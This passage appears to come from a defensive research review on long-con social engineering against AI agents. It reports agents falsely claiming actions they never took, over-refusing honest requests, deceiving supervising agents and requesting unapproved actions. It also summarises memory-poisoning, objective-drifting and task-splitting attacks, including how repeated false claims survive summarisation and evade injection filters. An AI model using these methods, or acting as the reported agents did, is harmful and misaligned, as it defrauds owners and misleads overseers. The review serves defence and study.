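| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 31.6% | 246 | 5% |
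| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 75.0% | 6.7% | 191 | 0% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 94.4% | 13.8% | 227 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 90.0% | 9.9% | 120 | 0% |

The last three columns cover the Chinese scenarios, and the false claims are totals over 160 conversations.

Workplace scams, the kind closest to Holm's, had the lowest success rate in Chinese, at 31.7%, but succeeded 65.0% of the time in English. He et al. attribute such gaps to language and culture, but they wrote the Chinese and English scenarios separately, so some of the difference may come from differences between the scams.

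An attack counts as a success even if the agent makes only one small payment. The average loss per Chinese scenario varied much more than the success rates, from 53 yuan for GPT-5.4 to 3,536 yuan for Qwen3-8B. The weaker models apparently kept paying for longer.

In one conversation, GLM-5 made six payments to a supposed mother, from 50 yuan up to 5,000. It refused to use a link she sent because it didn't trust the page, but it also told her to ask for a transfer whenever she needed money. He et al. think that agents like this one judge each request separately and don't consider the growing total. The retired teacher made the same mistake when she treated each fee as the last.

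### Why agents didn't check

The agents' instructions told them to verify suspicious requests through independent channels. In the Chinese-language tests, the 11 models still checked an average of only about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked.

Checking didn't always help. DeepSeek-v4 checked more than any other model, yet three-quarters of the Chinese-language scams against it succeeded. In one English conversation, it contacted every available source about a family emergency and then paid out $6,550. The scammer's accomplices had answered each time, so the model never got independent confirmation.

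At the first two of SEA's four difficulty levels, the scammer knows little about the owner, and the agent can ask relatives, who truthfully deny the story. At the third, the scammer knows private details such as recent payments, and nobody is available to confirm or deny the story. Accomplices appear only at the fourth and hardest level, where they confirm it.

Attack success rose sharply at the third level in both languages. For Qwen3-8B in Chinese, it was 72.5% at the first level and 94.9% at the fourth. He et al. conclude that the ability to check is the main defence, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. At the third level, the scammer also knows more and makes five to eight requests instead of one to three. If an agent had an independent 20% chance of granting each request, the scammer would get at least one payment 36% of the time with two requests and 74% of the time with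 six. Losing the ability to check also makes less difference to agents that rarely check.

The benchmark also records the turn at which an agent first recognises the scam and keeps refusing. The average for the 11 models tested in Chinese was turn 38, but that includes cases where the agent never noticed the scam, for which the researchers entered the maximum number of turns. The average is also a poor measure of safety. With extra safety instructions, GPT-5.4 almost never lost anything in Chinese, yet its average was turn 40. It probably refused many requests without ever identifying the sender as a scammer.

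Agents often claimed to have done things they hadn't, such as calling the police. Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims in 160 scam conversations, but only three in 40 conversations with honest people. He et al. argue that much of Opus 4.6's apparent safety consists of these claims. If the agent falsely says it has sent money, the owner's money is still safe. The greater danger is that an owner who reads that the agent has called the police, or checked with a relative, won't do it themselves.

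### Safety instructions and training

He et al. added five safety rules to the instructions of GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. One rule required the agent to confirm a person's identity through an independent channel before any transfer. The rules nearly eliminated successful scams against GPT-5.4 in Chinese, but in English they only reduced the attack success rate from 43.1% to 16.3%. For GLM-5, the rate fell from 61.8% to 36.9% in Chinese and from 53.7% to 35.0% in English.

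GPT-5.4 resisted partly because it was reluctant in general. It refused 45% of honest Chinese requests without the rules and 55% with them, even though the relatives and colleagues it could contact would have confirmed that the requests were genuine. Refusals like these would frustrate the furniture maker's real suppliers. The rules helped GLM-5 more. Without them, it carried out every honest Chinese request but checked only 10% of them first. With them, it carried out 90%, and had checked first in 82.5% of all cases.

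The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B to resist scams. GPT-5.4 generated new scams, tested them on the model and used the results to improve them. The model received a reward each time it checked a claim and a penalty each time it took a dangerous action, such as sending money to a scammer. The training included honest requests too, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

Training reduced the attack success rate from 84.3% to 38.8% in Chinese and from 90.0% to 41.3% in English. The trained model still completed 87.5% of honest Chinese requests, usually after checking them. Rewarding each step seems to have increased checking. In a smaller test, the model checked 25% of claims when rewarded at each step, compared with 14% when rewarded only at the end of the conversation. But GPT-5.4 played the scammer in both the training and the final test, so the model may partly have learned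 to resist GPT-5.4's style, and a different scammer might succeed more often.

People took about an hour to write each of the benchmark's scenarios, which succeeded 84.3% of the time against the untrained Qwen3-8B in Chinese. Scenarios that language models wrote from a short specification succeeded at most 31.3% of the time. The model-written scenarios often demanded unrealistic sums immediately or mentioned things that weren't in the owner's records. This suggests that gradual escalation helps a scam succeed, though the two sets of scenarios also differed in other ways.

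Adding prompt injection to the scams made them less effective against some models. When the scammer's messages also told Opus 4.6 to ignore its safety rules, the attack success rate in Chinese fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, probably because the commands made the model more cautious. Against GPT-6, however, the success rate rose from 16.9% to 42.5%. Holm's emails contain no such commands, so they wouldn't trigger this caution.

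### Attacks spread over many steps

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer attacks on six models from 2025 or earlier. Its benchmark has 644 cases covering five types of attack in 28 simulated environments.

In objective drifting, the attacker gradually changes the agent's goal. For example, an owner asks a shopping agent to find low prices, and the attacker adds text favouring a particular brand to product pages. Each addition looks minor, but together they can change what the agent buys. Objective drifting worked 92.2% of the time on Qwen-3 and 73.7% on GPT-5.1, but only 15.8% on Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

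Those last two models were much more vulnerable to memory poisoning. The attacker planted false notes about the owner's preferences, and the agent later retrieved them while handling a request it would normally have refused. The attack worked 67.3% of the time on Gemini and 38.8% on Claude. Each type of attack used its own tasks, so success rates aren't directly comparable across types. Still, a model that resists hostile text on a web page may accept similar text from its own memory.

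Jiang and colleagues also tried defences designed for single messages. One kind added text to the agent's prompt, either telling it to behave safely or reminding it of the owner's original request. The other was a filter that looked for malicious text. The table gives the average attack success rate across the six models.

| Attack | No defence | Reminder | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading the agent to carry out a harmful task | 56% | 24% | 53% |
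| Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking actions | 91% | 72% | 54% |
| Shifting the agent's objective | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Adding a harmful task to an honest one | 54% | 47% | 12% |
| Poisoning the agent's memory | 51% | 32% | 38% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that these defences don't transfer reliably to long attacks. The filter worked fairly well against drifting and added tasks, where the attacker had to place text meant to redirect the agent. It did much worse against memory poisoning, where the attacker's system rewrote the planted text until another model rated it inconspicuous enough.

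Of the five methods, splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking actions worked best, even against Claude (73.3%). It is also the closest to Holm's method, since correcting an invoice or sending a payment schedule looks harmless. But the attacker here was the agent's own user, who already had the right to give it instructions, while Holm has to build trust first.

Attacks with more turns succeeded more often. Against GPT-5.1, attempts to add a harmful task succeeded 2% of the time with a single standard message and 21.5% of the time with up to five adaptive ones. This doesn't show that the agent came to trust the attacker, because an attacker with five turns also has more chances to find something that works and can learn from each failure.

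### What survives to the next session

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after an attacker plants one instruction and does nothing more. They gave an agent a series of tasks, each in a new session, and hid the instruction in something the agent read in the first session. The instruction might tell the agent to pay $10 to a particular account or to recommend a certain hotel.

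The benchmark has 155 of these series and works with five memory systems. The researchers had a language model improve the planted text for each system by testing it in a separate environment. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna with the improved text, on series of tasks from the same area of work.

| Memory system | What it gives the agent later | Stored the text | Retrieved it in later tasks | Agent obeyed after retrieval | Later tasks affected |
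|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Notes on whole sessions | 98% | 93% | 47% | 44% |
| Letta | A core memory that is always visible, plus search results | 96% | 72% | 64% | 46% |
| Memora | Extracted facts, with the original sessions linked to them | 99% | 93% | 32% | 30% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 77% | 72% | 29% | 21% |
| Graphiti | Facts about how people and things are related | 100% | 31% | 30% | 9% |

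The last column is the product of the two before it:

$$P(\text{affected})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{obeyed}\mid\text{retrieved}).$$

The systems differed mainly in what they returned from memory, not in what they stored. Graphiti stored the planted text every time but usually returned short facts that left out the instruction. A-MEM and Memora can return much of the original session, so they returned the instruction in more than 90% of later tasks.

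These results may understate the danger from Holm, because his most useful false statement is a factual claim rather than an instruction. Mem0 sometimes dropped the planted instruction during extraction, but in Kwon's tests it always kept a tentative remark about someone's job and rewrote it as a fact. Graphiti seems well suited to returning a statement that connects Holm, the job of finance director and the hinge supplier, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this kind of claim.

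The planted text could also be copied within memory, because after an agent obeyed it, the memory system might save a record of the agent's actions that included the instruction. In A-MEM, about 63% of the sessions that retrieved the text included a copy from a later session. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like an established practice. The agent's obedience could thus create the sort of routine that a scammer spends weeks building with a person.

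### Useful memory is exposed memory

A memory system is useful if it retrieves information from weeks ago when a new task calls for it. The search that finds an honest supplier's delivery terms can also find text an attacker planted, since both are relevant to the task. Unless the system also considers where a memory came from, improving its recall is likely to make it retrieve the attacker's text more often.

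Yang and colleagues have some evidence for this from another test. They filled each memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack, then asked a question about those conversations at the end. A-MEM and Memora answered most accurately (77% and 75%). These two also retrieved the planted text most often, in 38% and 44% of later tasks.

The trade-off doesn't always hold, however. Graphiti answered 70% of the questions correctly but retrieved the planted text in only 5% of tasks. Mem0 had the lowest accuracy (64%), yet it retrieved the text in 19% of tasks. With only five systems, it's hard to separate the trade-off from other differences in their design.

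Dash and colleagues found a larger difference between the two agent frameworks they tested. They got false or hostile content into OpenClaw's memory in 34% of attempts and into HERMES's in 67%. Once stored, the content influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Averaged across attack types, about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES succeeded at both stages.

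HERMES and OpenClaw ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, but HERMES saves information more freely and summarises its memory more often. A planted entry is also more likely to come up again in HERMES, because it loads its memory automatically while OpenClaw has to search for entries. Dash and colleagues argue that HERMES's choices help with long tasks, but they didn't measure the benefit.

The gap between OpenClaw and HERMES was widest for false information that looked like an ordinary fact, which entered memory in 8% of attempts on OpenClaw and 64.5% on HERMES. Holm's remark about his job is the same kind of content. Repetition also helped the attacker. A claim that appeared in several places survived summarisation in 45% of attempts on OpenClaw and 85% on HERMES, because the model treated repetition as a sign of importance. An attacker can repeat a claim unobtrusively by signing every email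 "finance director".

Prompt-injection filters often missed attacks that looked like ordinary content. PromptArmor, the best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested, detected 84% of attacks with recognisable patterns, such as an explicit command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that resembled normal information. Its false-positive rate was 1%.

### Agents that deceive other agents

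Boots, whose experiments had one agent ask another to release a briefing without permission, also tested whether a claim of authority made a difference and found that it didn't. When the requesting agent called itself the verification coordinator, the other agent still refused to mark unsupported figures as verified. But it tried to release the briefing without permission in all 60 cases, with or without the claim, so the claim could not have raised the rate.

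In Boots's tests of defences, showing the agent where each report came from *increased* unauthorised requests from 47.5% to 76%. A record of sources can help an agent confirm that a report is genuine, but it doesn't show what the agent's owner has permitted. When Boots also gave the agent the results of evidence checks and told it to compare each action with its actual permissions, unauthorised requests fell to 15%. He changed several things together, so it isn't clear which one helped most.

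*Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) extended this work to groups of agents. Apparent agreement among several services made little difference to whether agents accepted a false claim. Agents accepted it without proper evidence in 75% of cases when one service had published all the reports and in 78% when several had, a difference that could easily be chance.

Correcting the claim afterwards didn't eliminate the agents' errors. After a warning that named only the original source, 14.4% of their decisions were still wrong, compared with 8.1% when the warning also named the later reports that relied on that source. Giving agents a fresh conversation didn't clearly improve their decisions, and after every kind of correction, all the coordinating agents still asked to take an action that nobody had approved. If the furniture maker discovered that Holm was an impostor,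 it should correct every note and record that depended on his claims, but shouldn't assume that this would stop the agent from exceeding its permissions.

All of Boots's results come from Qwen3-4B, a very small model. *Is it my preference?* identifies another limit on source records. An agent can mistake another user's true preference for its own user's even when the record correctly shows who posted it.

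There is also some evidence that an agent's trust in another agent depends on how the other agent behaves over time. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a supervising agent rated its trust in a working agent after each task in a long series. Models that deceived the supervisor more often ended up with lower ratings. DeepSeek V3-0324 deceived it about 80% of the time and scored below −0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is encouraging if the other party misbehaves throughout, but Holm gives the agent almost nothing to notice until his last request. The ratings also don't show whether a trusted worker could get the supervisor to approve something risky.

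### Does a longer honest history help the attacker?

Strangers can already get a lot from an agent without first building trust. In a trial with live agents, Shapira and colleagues found that the agents complied with most requests from people who had no authority over them. When one researcher claimed to be short of time and asked for a list of emails, an agent gave him the senders and subject lines of 124, most of which had nothing to do with him. The agents refused only when a request was obviously suspicious.

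*ClawSafety* (2026) comes closest to varying the length of the history. It tested attacks on workplace agents after conversations of 10, 20, 40 and 64 turns. Longer conversations made the attacks more effective, with little further gain after 40 turns. The paper's explanation is that the agent learns the team's habits and relationships and becomes more willing to follow instructions from sources it trusts. However, all the turns took place in one session, and the attacker didn't use them to earn a good reputation. This part of the study also covered only eight cases and two models.

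In the same study, the agent revealed all 40 secrets the researchers had planted when messages came from named colleagues, but only 19 when job titles replaced the names. A familiar name may therefore be one of the main things Holm gains from his correspondence. An attacker who took over a real colleague's mailbox would have a familiar name from the first day.

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) tested the effect of past decisions by adding invented exchanges to the start of a conversation. Eight models received the same 50 ambiguous requests for help with cybersecurity. They complied 75.3% of the time with no earlier exchange, 81.0% after a record of agreeing to requests and 57.8% after a record of refusing them. A record of refusals lowered compliance about three times as much as a record of agreement raised it. If this also holds across sessions, an attacker has a strong reason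 to avoid asking for anything the agent would refuse, because the refusal might end up in its memory.

An attacker can also use someone else's honest history with an agent. *ContextLure* (2026) considers an attacker who can read an agent's ordinary conversations but can't change them. The attacker later sends one message that cites something true from those conversations to justify an unauthorised action. Holm doesn't need to spy on anyone, because he took part in the conversations himself.

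None of these studies varies how long an attacker behaves honestly, across separate sessions, before trying to exploit the agent, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. The success rate of a full long con against an agent is therefore unknown. The existing figures cover parts of the problem, such as how often agents resist a scam in one conversation or ignore a planted memory.

The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could have the same person make the same request after zero, three and 18 honest dealings with the agent, each in a new session. They would also need a version in which someone else had those dealings, to separate trust in the attacker from the effects of a fuller memory, which made planted text less effective in Yang and colleagues' tests. About 140 attempts for each number of dealings would usually be enough to detect a rise in the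 success rate from 20% to 35%.

It's hard to predict how much slow trust-building helps an attacker. Citing an earlier agreement worked well in Boots's tests, and starting with an easier request worked well in tests by Meincke and colleagues. But many agents already do what strangers ask, so building trust first can't raise the success rate much.

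## Which signs of escalation can be detected, and how early?

If a monitor had treated Holm's request for the payment schedule as a warning, it would have had two weeks to act. Such a warning is a marker of escalation, an event or trend that is more common in a relationship heading for exploitation than in an honest one. Its value depends on how often honest people do the same thing, which the likelihood ratio measures:

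$$\mathrm{LR}=\frac{P(\text{marker}\mid\text{hostile})}{P(\text{marker}\mid\text{honest})}.$$

If a marker has a likelihood ratio of 10, seeing it makes the odds that the relationship is hostile ten times higher. A marker with a ratio of 1 is useless because it doesn't change the odds.

### Eight possible markers

Research on fraud and grooming suggests eight markers to look for in an agent's logs. The table starts with those with the strongest evidence from human relationships.

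| Marker | How it might appear in the logs | In honest relationships | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy from third parties | A request not to copy in a colleague or not to check with one | 3% in one survey, though payroll and legal work need confidentiality | Fairly strong: 32% of abusers encouraged secrets |
| Early collection of personal facts | Questions about who approves payments and when they are away | 56% of honest simulated chats | Strong that scammers do it, weak as a warning |
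| A move to a less supervised channel | A request to continue on a private address or messaging app | Plausibly common, since colleagues also switch to the phone | Moderate: frequent in recorded scams |
| A change in who is writing | A new style or new working hours under the same name | Holidays, staff turnover and shared mailboxes all cause it | Moderate: scam-company insiders call hand-overs normal |
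| Sudden urgency | A deadline that arrives together with a request for money | Probably common near payment dates | Mixed: common in victims' reports, rare in recorded scams |
| A refused request that returns reworded | A new request that would have the same effect as one the agent refused | Likely whenever someone still needs the thing | Limited: victims' interviews |
| A test request | A small request for information or access that the sender hasn't needed before | Probably very common | Limited: Whitty says only that scammers may make one |
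| A daily routine of contact | Messages at regular times, with little business in them | Normal between people who work together | Limited: victims' interviews and one published transcript |

The interviews and recordings behind the last six rows cover only scams, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from them. The survey by Jeglic and colleagues has a comparison group, and its secrecy figures give a ratio of about 11, but a purchasing department may be very different from the setting surveyed.

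The figure for personal facts comes from *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2025). The paper uses simulated LinkedIn-style conversations, written by GPT-4-Turbo, in which one person approaches another about a job, a grant, an interview or a research project. Human annotators had labelled 400 of them and marked the first request for personal information. Such a request appeared in 212 of the 215 hostile conversations and 104 of the 185 honest ones, so it was only about 1.8 times as common in the hostile ones. It usually came a little sooner in hostile conversations, in the third message instead of the fifth.

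The absence of a request was much more informative. Only 1% of the hostile conversations contained no request, compared with 44% of the honest ones, so a conversation without one was very probably safe. This may not hold outside the simulation, because the simulated attackers were told to seek sensitive information, while an attacker like Holm asks for nothing in his first three weeks.

The ranking is different for agents. It is based on how well each tactic works, because experiments have mostly measured that rather than whether the tactic distinguishes attackers from honest people. The test request ranks first because making an easier request beforehand had the largest effect in the tests by Meincke and colleagues. Repeated attempts rank second because Jiang and colleagues succeeded far more often with several adaptive messages than with one, though they weren't testing reworded requests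 in particular. Urgency had a small effect, and private details about the owner may have helped the scammers in the harder tasks of He and colleagues. These experiments offer little evidence about secrecy, daily contact, a change of channel or a change of writer.

A small test request may work best on an agent, but it is a weak sign of escalation because honest suppliers make small requests all the time.

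### Why the best-known grooming scores are too high

Most work on detecting grooming automatically goes back to one competition. In PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012), teams had to name the offenders in a large set of chat logs and then pick out the lines that gave them away. The organisers scored both parts with versions of

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R},$$

where precision, $P$, is the share of alarms that are correct and recall, $R$, is the share of offenders (or lines) that the system finds. With $\beta=0.5$, precision matters more, and with $\beta=3$, recall does. F1 weights them equally.

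The team that was best at naming offenders scored 0.93 on that part but 0.0002 on finding the lines, where the best score was 0.48. The two parts use different values of $\beta$, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a system could evidently name an offender without locating the evidence. If a system like that raised an alarm about Holm, the owner would have to read six weeks of email to find out why.

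Scores have risen since. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* (Hamm and McKeever, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.99 for identifying offenders with LLaMA 3.2 1B, a very small language model. The data make the task easier than it should be, so this score does not show that the problem is solved.

All the grooming chats involve decoys, and the honest chats come from other sources, mainly public chat channels and Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random. A detector can therefore score well by recognising where a chat came from. Hamm and McKeever point out that the chats are also labelled by source, so an Omegle chat counts as harmless even if it contains grooming.

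*Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) describes a more serious problem for studying slow attacks. The organisers cut each chat wherever there was a gap of more than 25 minutes, left out the longest pieces and didn't keep the rest in order. The pieces therefore don't show how a relationship develops over weeks, and researchers can't use them to measure how early a detector raises an alarm. The honest chats also include hardly any close relationships, although a detector would have to distinguish a long, friendly and innocent correspondence from Holm's.

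Grooming was also fairly common in the data, making up 2.58% of the pieces. *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms* gives another count, with 142 offenders among the 97,671 users in the training set, or about one in 690.

Leiva-Bianchi, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of machine learning methods in detecting grooming*, pooled results from many such detectors, most of them tested on the PAN chats or on others from the same decoy organisation. They report average accuracies of up to 92%, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 97% of the time on the full PAN collection. The false-positive rate, the share of honest cases that a detector wrongly flags, is more useful. Only one of the studies they reviewed reported specificity, which is 100% minus that rate.

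### How early can an alarm come?

Vogt and colleagues tried to make the test more realistic. They combined full-length grooming chats with non-grooming excerpts from the PAN data, and had the detector reassess each chat after every message. It could raise an alarm at any point but could not declare a chat safe while messages were still arriving. If it could, they warn, an offender could get past it with "long and harmless openings", such as Holm's first three weeks.

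To compare detectors, Vogt and colleagues used latency-F1, which lowers a detector's score when its alarms come late. An alarm after message $l$ receives the penalty

$$\mathrm{penalty}(l)=-1+\frac{2}{1+e^{-p(l-1)}},$$

which is 0 for the first message and approaches 1 as the delay grows. The constant $p$ sets how fast it rises. The detector's speed is 1 minus the median penalty across the grooming chats it caught, and

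$$F_{\text{latency}}=F_1\times\text{speed}.$$

Vogt and colleagues chose $p$ so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at message 90, by which point a typical chat contained about 20 grooming messages. A detector with an F1 of 0.8 would score 0.72 if its median alarm came at message 18, 0.40 at message 90 and 0.13 at message 200. Because the formula uses the median, the score doesn't depend on how late the slowest alarms are.

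An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, trained a detector on chats in which researchers had labelled individual messages according to luring communication theory. Exchanging personal information counted as harmless, because it also happens in ordinary conversations. Messages that groomed the child or tried to arrange contact counted as risky. A second version also learned from rewards, which were largest for early, correct alarms.

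In a test with 69 grooming chats and 11,733 honest ones, the detector trained on labels alone had a latency-F1 of 0.489, the version with rewards had 0.401, and the best older detector had 0.247. The older detector was slightly faster, but only 22% of its alarms were correct, compared with 63% and 55% for the new ones.

The version with rewards did best on a stricter test that counted an alarm only if it came at a risky message. It scored 0.365, and the best older detector scored 0.062. The older detector had often raised its alarm without good reason, during small talk. The ordinary score still counts such an alarm as a success if the chat later turns out to be grooming.

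The new detector raised its alarm early in grooming chats, but not especially early in the grooming itself. On average, the alarm came within the first fifth of a chat, but the chats were long, averaging about 2,050 messages. The detector's speed score of 0.57 suggests that the typical alarm came about five-sixths of the way to the 20th risky message.

The honest chats averaged only 36 messages, which probably also makes the detector look better than it is. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.5% of them. But it makes a new decision after every message, so it has more chances to be wrong in a longer chat, and a persistent agent may correspond with the same supplier for years. If every further 36 messages carried the same risk, an honest chat of 2,050 messages would have about a 24% chance of being wrongly flagged.

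A detector's score also depends on how common grooming is in the test data. One of the older detectors scored 0.81 when Vogt and colleagues tested it and 0.244 when An and colleagues did. In the original test, about one piece of chat in nine came from a grooming chat, while in the later one only about one chat in 170 was grooming. Judging by the published figures, the detector wrongly flagged about 2.6% of non-grooming cases in the original test and 2.1% in the later one. Because grooming was rarer in the later test, false alarms made up a larger share of all alarms. The detector's alarms also scored lower for speed, which explains the rest of the fall.

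Detectors may also underrate risk when an offender writes indirectly. Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, trained three models to sort four-message extracts from grooming chats into moderate, significant and severe risk. The correct label depended on how many grooming strategies human readers had found in the extract. The models had F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.90 for moderate risk, but only 0.26 to 0.49 for significant risk and 0.53 to 0.82 for severe risk. They tended to miss the danger in extracts that had coded words and odd spellings but nothing explicit. Coded language may not fully explain the low scores for significant risk, since a middle category is easy to confuse with its neighbours. Holm would be even harder to catch this way, because he writes in plain business English and means most of what he says.

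### Detecting scams in progress

Several detectors from 2026 analyse unfinished scam conversations. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 11,573 conversations from victims' reports to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. Models read each conversation up to a certain point and estimated whether the scammer was about to make the final move, such as asking for payment.

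A rule based only on the number of turns so far scored 77.6%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. BERT, a small language model trained for the task, scored 83.4%. Four general-purpose language models without special training scored between 63% and 70%, worse than the turn-counting rule. These models, which include GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, are now well behind the best, and newer ones might do better.

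The average warning came only 1.3 to 2 turns before the final stage, with each method's threshold set so that it raised a false alarm on 10% of the turns that weren't close to the end (Sun and colleagues). A turn in a victim's summary may stand for days of real conversation, so this could still leave time to act. Because every conversation in the collection is a scam, the 10% rate covers only false alarms in the earlier part of scams. It doesn't measure how often the same methods would flag honest people.

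Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification*, built a chatbot that uses GPT-4o to assign messages to Whitty's seven stages. They tested it on 152 passages from Reddit, each without its context. It chose the right stage for 100 of them but recognised only eight of the 28 that described the first request for money. It classified the other 20 as later requests.

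The chatbot had still detected that something was wrong in those 20 passages, but it couldn't distinguish a first request from a fifth, which nobody could do reliably without the history. Liu and colleagues expect it to do better with context, though they didn't test this.

*Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams* (Ghafariasl, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that re-estimated the risk, from 0 to 10, after each turn of a conversation. The best was off by 1.56 points on average, while another tended to overrate the risk in harmless conversations. Language models wrote and scored the conversations, and the test set contained only 40, none longer than eight turns. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) describes a detector that analyzes phone calls as they happen. The component that carries information forward from earlier in the call contributed most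 to its performance.

Attacks on AI models also show some early signs. *PsychoPass* (2026) covers six-turn conversations in which a user may be trying to talk a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. A classifier based on how the conversation changed from turn to turn scored 0.70 when given all six turns and 0.61 when given only the first two, where 0.5 is chance. This is some of the most direct evidence that escalation against an AI can be detected before it is complete, but the signal is weak and these attackers spent no time earning trust.

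Today's strong language models err in a different way, by flagging too many honest conversations. In the current version of their paper, Şenol and colleagues test ten of these models on 1,000 further simulated conversations, half of them honest. The models caught between 69% and 99% of the attacks, but their precision implies that they also flagged between 23% and 57% of the honest conversations. A group of much simpler classifiers, trained on 400 labelled examples, caught 96% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 19% of the honest conversations. However, these classifiers had an advantage because GPT-4-Turbo wrote both the training and the test conversations, and the classifiers may have learned its writing patterns.

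### When almost everyone is honest

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one relationship in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 90% of hostile relationships and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The chance that an alarm is correct is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.0001}{0.9\times0.0001+0.01\times0.9999}\approx0.9\%.$$

The owner would investigate about 111 honest people for every attacker. The table applies the same calculation to published results, using false-positive rates calculated from precision and recall.

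| Detector | Attacks caught | Honest cases wrongly flagged | Alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Newer grooming detector, with rewards | 99% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Older grooming detector, in the later test | 100% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Simple classifiers on simulated outreach | 96% | 19% | 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Sol on simulated outreach | 95% | 49% | 0.02% |

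The rate of one attack in 10,000 is an assumption, and a company that attackers have singled out would face a higher one. At one in 100, about 48% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be correct.

Combining markers can help a lot, but only if honest people rarely show them together. Suppose the owner uses two detectors like the one in the example and investigates only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are unrelated, the pair catches 81% of attacks, and about 45% of the joint alarms are correct. But errors are seldom unrelated. A supplier with a cash-flow problem may be in a hurry and also repeat a request the agent refused. If a tenth of the honest people who set off one detector also set off the other, only about 7% of joint alarms are correct.

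*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 102,054 scam reports and found at least two persuasion techniques, such as authority and urgency, in 76% of them. Each additional technique was associated with a 26% higher expected loss. But the reports don't include honest conversations, so they can't show whether combined techniques distinguish scams from legitimate requests. A bank's real fraud department also speaks with authority and asks people to act quickly.

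Another option is to check only when someone asks for something that could do serious harm. Suppose 2% of honest suppliers ask to change their bank details, while every attacker like Holm does. 10,000 relationships would then produce about 200 honest requests and one hostile one. If the owner ran the original detector only on these requests, about 31% of its alarms would be correct. That figure is probably too high, because an honest request to change bank details looks more suspicious than most honest emails.

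With so few requests, the owner may not need the detector. Someone could phone all 201 suppliers on numbers the company already had, which would expose Holm however trustworthy his emails looked. Checking is harder for people in relationships. *When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (2026) criticises earlier research for treating checking as an easy and rational step, when online daters also have to weigh the social and emotional consequences of acting on a suspicion. Calling a supplier's accounts office has few such consequences.

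Some banks already run checks when they flag a payment as suspicious. In the setting that Ma and colleagues studied, the bank calls the customer and asks how the payment came about. Their system, EARS, uses the conversation to try to identify the kind of scam the customer has met. It chose the correct one of six broad scam types in 84% of 1,115 real customer-service conversations. This figure doesn't measure how often EARS would mistake an honest payment for a scam.

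This kind of check is designed to act late. If it covered only bank details, Holm would still receive the payment schedule in the fourth week, along with anything else the owner hadn't thought to protect.

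## Can a check that sees one message at a time catch the attack?

A per-turn check can stop Holm if the furniture maker never lets its agent change bank details. If the agent may change them for honest suppliers, a check that reads only Holm's request can't distinguish him from an honest supplier. And if he spreads the change over several requests, each harmless on its own, the check will find nothing wrong with any of them.

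### Acts that the owner always forbids

Suppose the owner forbids the agent to change a supplier's bank details. A check compares each command with a list of forbidden ones before the software runs it. By the sixth week Holm may have convinced the agent to try the change, but the check blocks the command. The check doesn't need to remember earlier messages, because nothing in them could make the command acceptable.

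Such a check should examine the agent's actions rather than the sender's words, because Holm can phrase his request in countless ways that all lead to the same command. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of such rules for irreversible actions. The agent must hold a valid permission, the action must fall within the scope the operator set, the request must come from a source with the authority to make it, and the terms of the task must cover the action. These conditions are checked against the system's records without using a language model, so persuasion can't change the result. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a certain class of filters that rewrite incoming text can't make every input safe, but the proof doesn't cover a rule that rejects a command.

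The drawback of the ban is that an employee has to handle every genuine change of bank. The ban must also cover every other way to get the same result. If the agent can't edit an account number but can register a new supplier, or pay an invoice to whatever account is printed on it, Holm can ask for that instead. Wu and colleagues point out that any action that passes their rules is within the policy the operator declared. A harmful action that passes therefore shows that the policy allows something the operator didn't intend, which the operator can fix by tightening the policy.

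### Acts that depend on an earlier claim

Many companies would prefer a more flexible rule, such as letting the agent change bank details when the supplier's finance director asks. Holm claimed that job in the second week, and whether his request is proper or fraudulent depends on whether he holds it. A check that reads only the sixth-week email has just a polite request and a new account number to assess, and the agent's note about him would add only what he said about himself.

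Out-of-band verification, such as a phone call to the supplier, would give the check a fact that Holm doesn't control. Without such a fact, improving the model can raise the check's performance only up to a limit.

To see why, let $x$ be everything the check sees, and let $a(x)$ be the probability that it raises an alarm when it sees $x$. Its detection rate $D$ and false-positive rate $F$ are

$$D=\sum_x P(x\mid\text{attack})\,a(x),\qquad F=\sum_x P(x\mid\text{honest})\,a(x).$$

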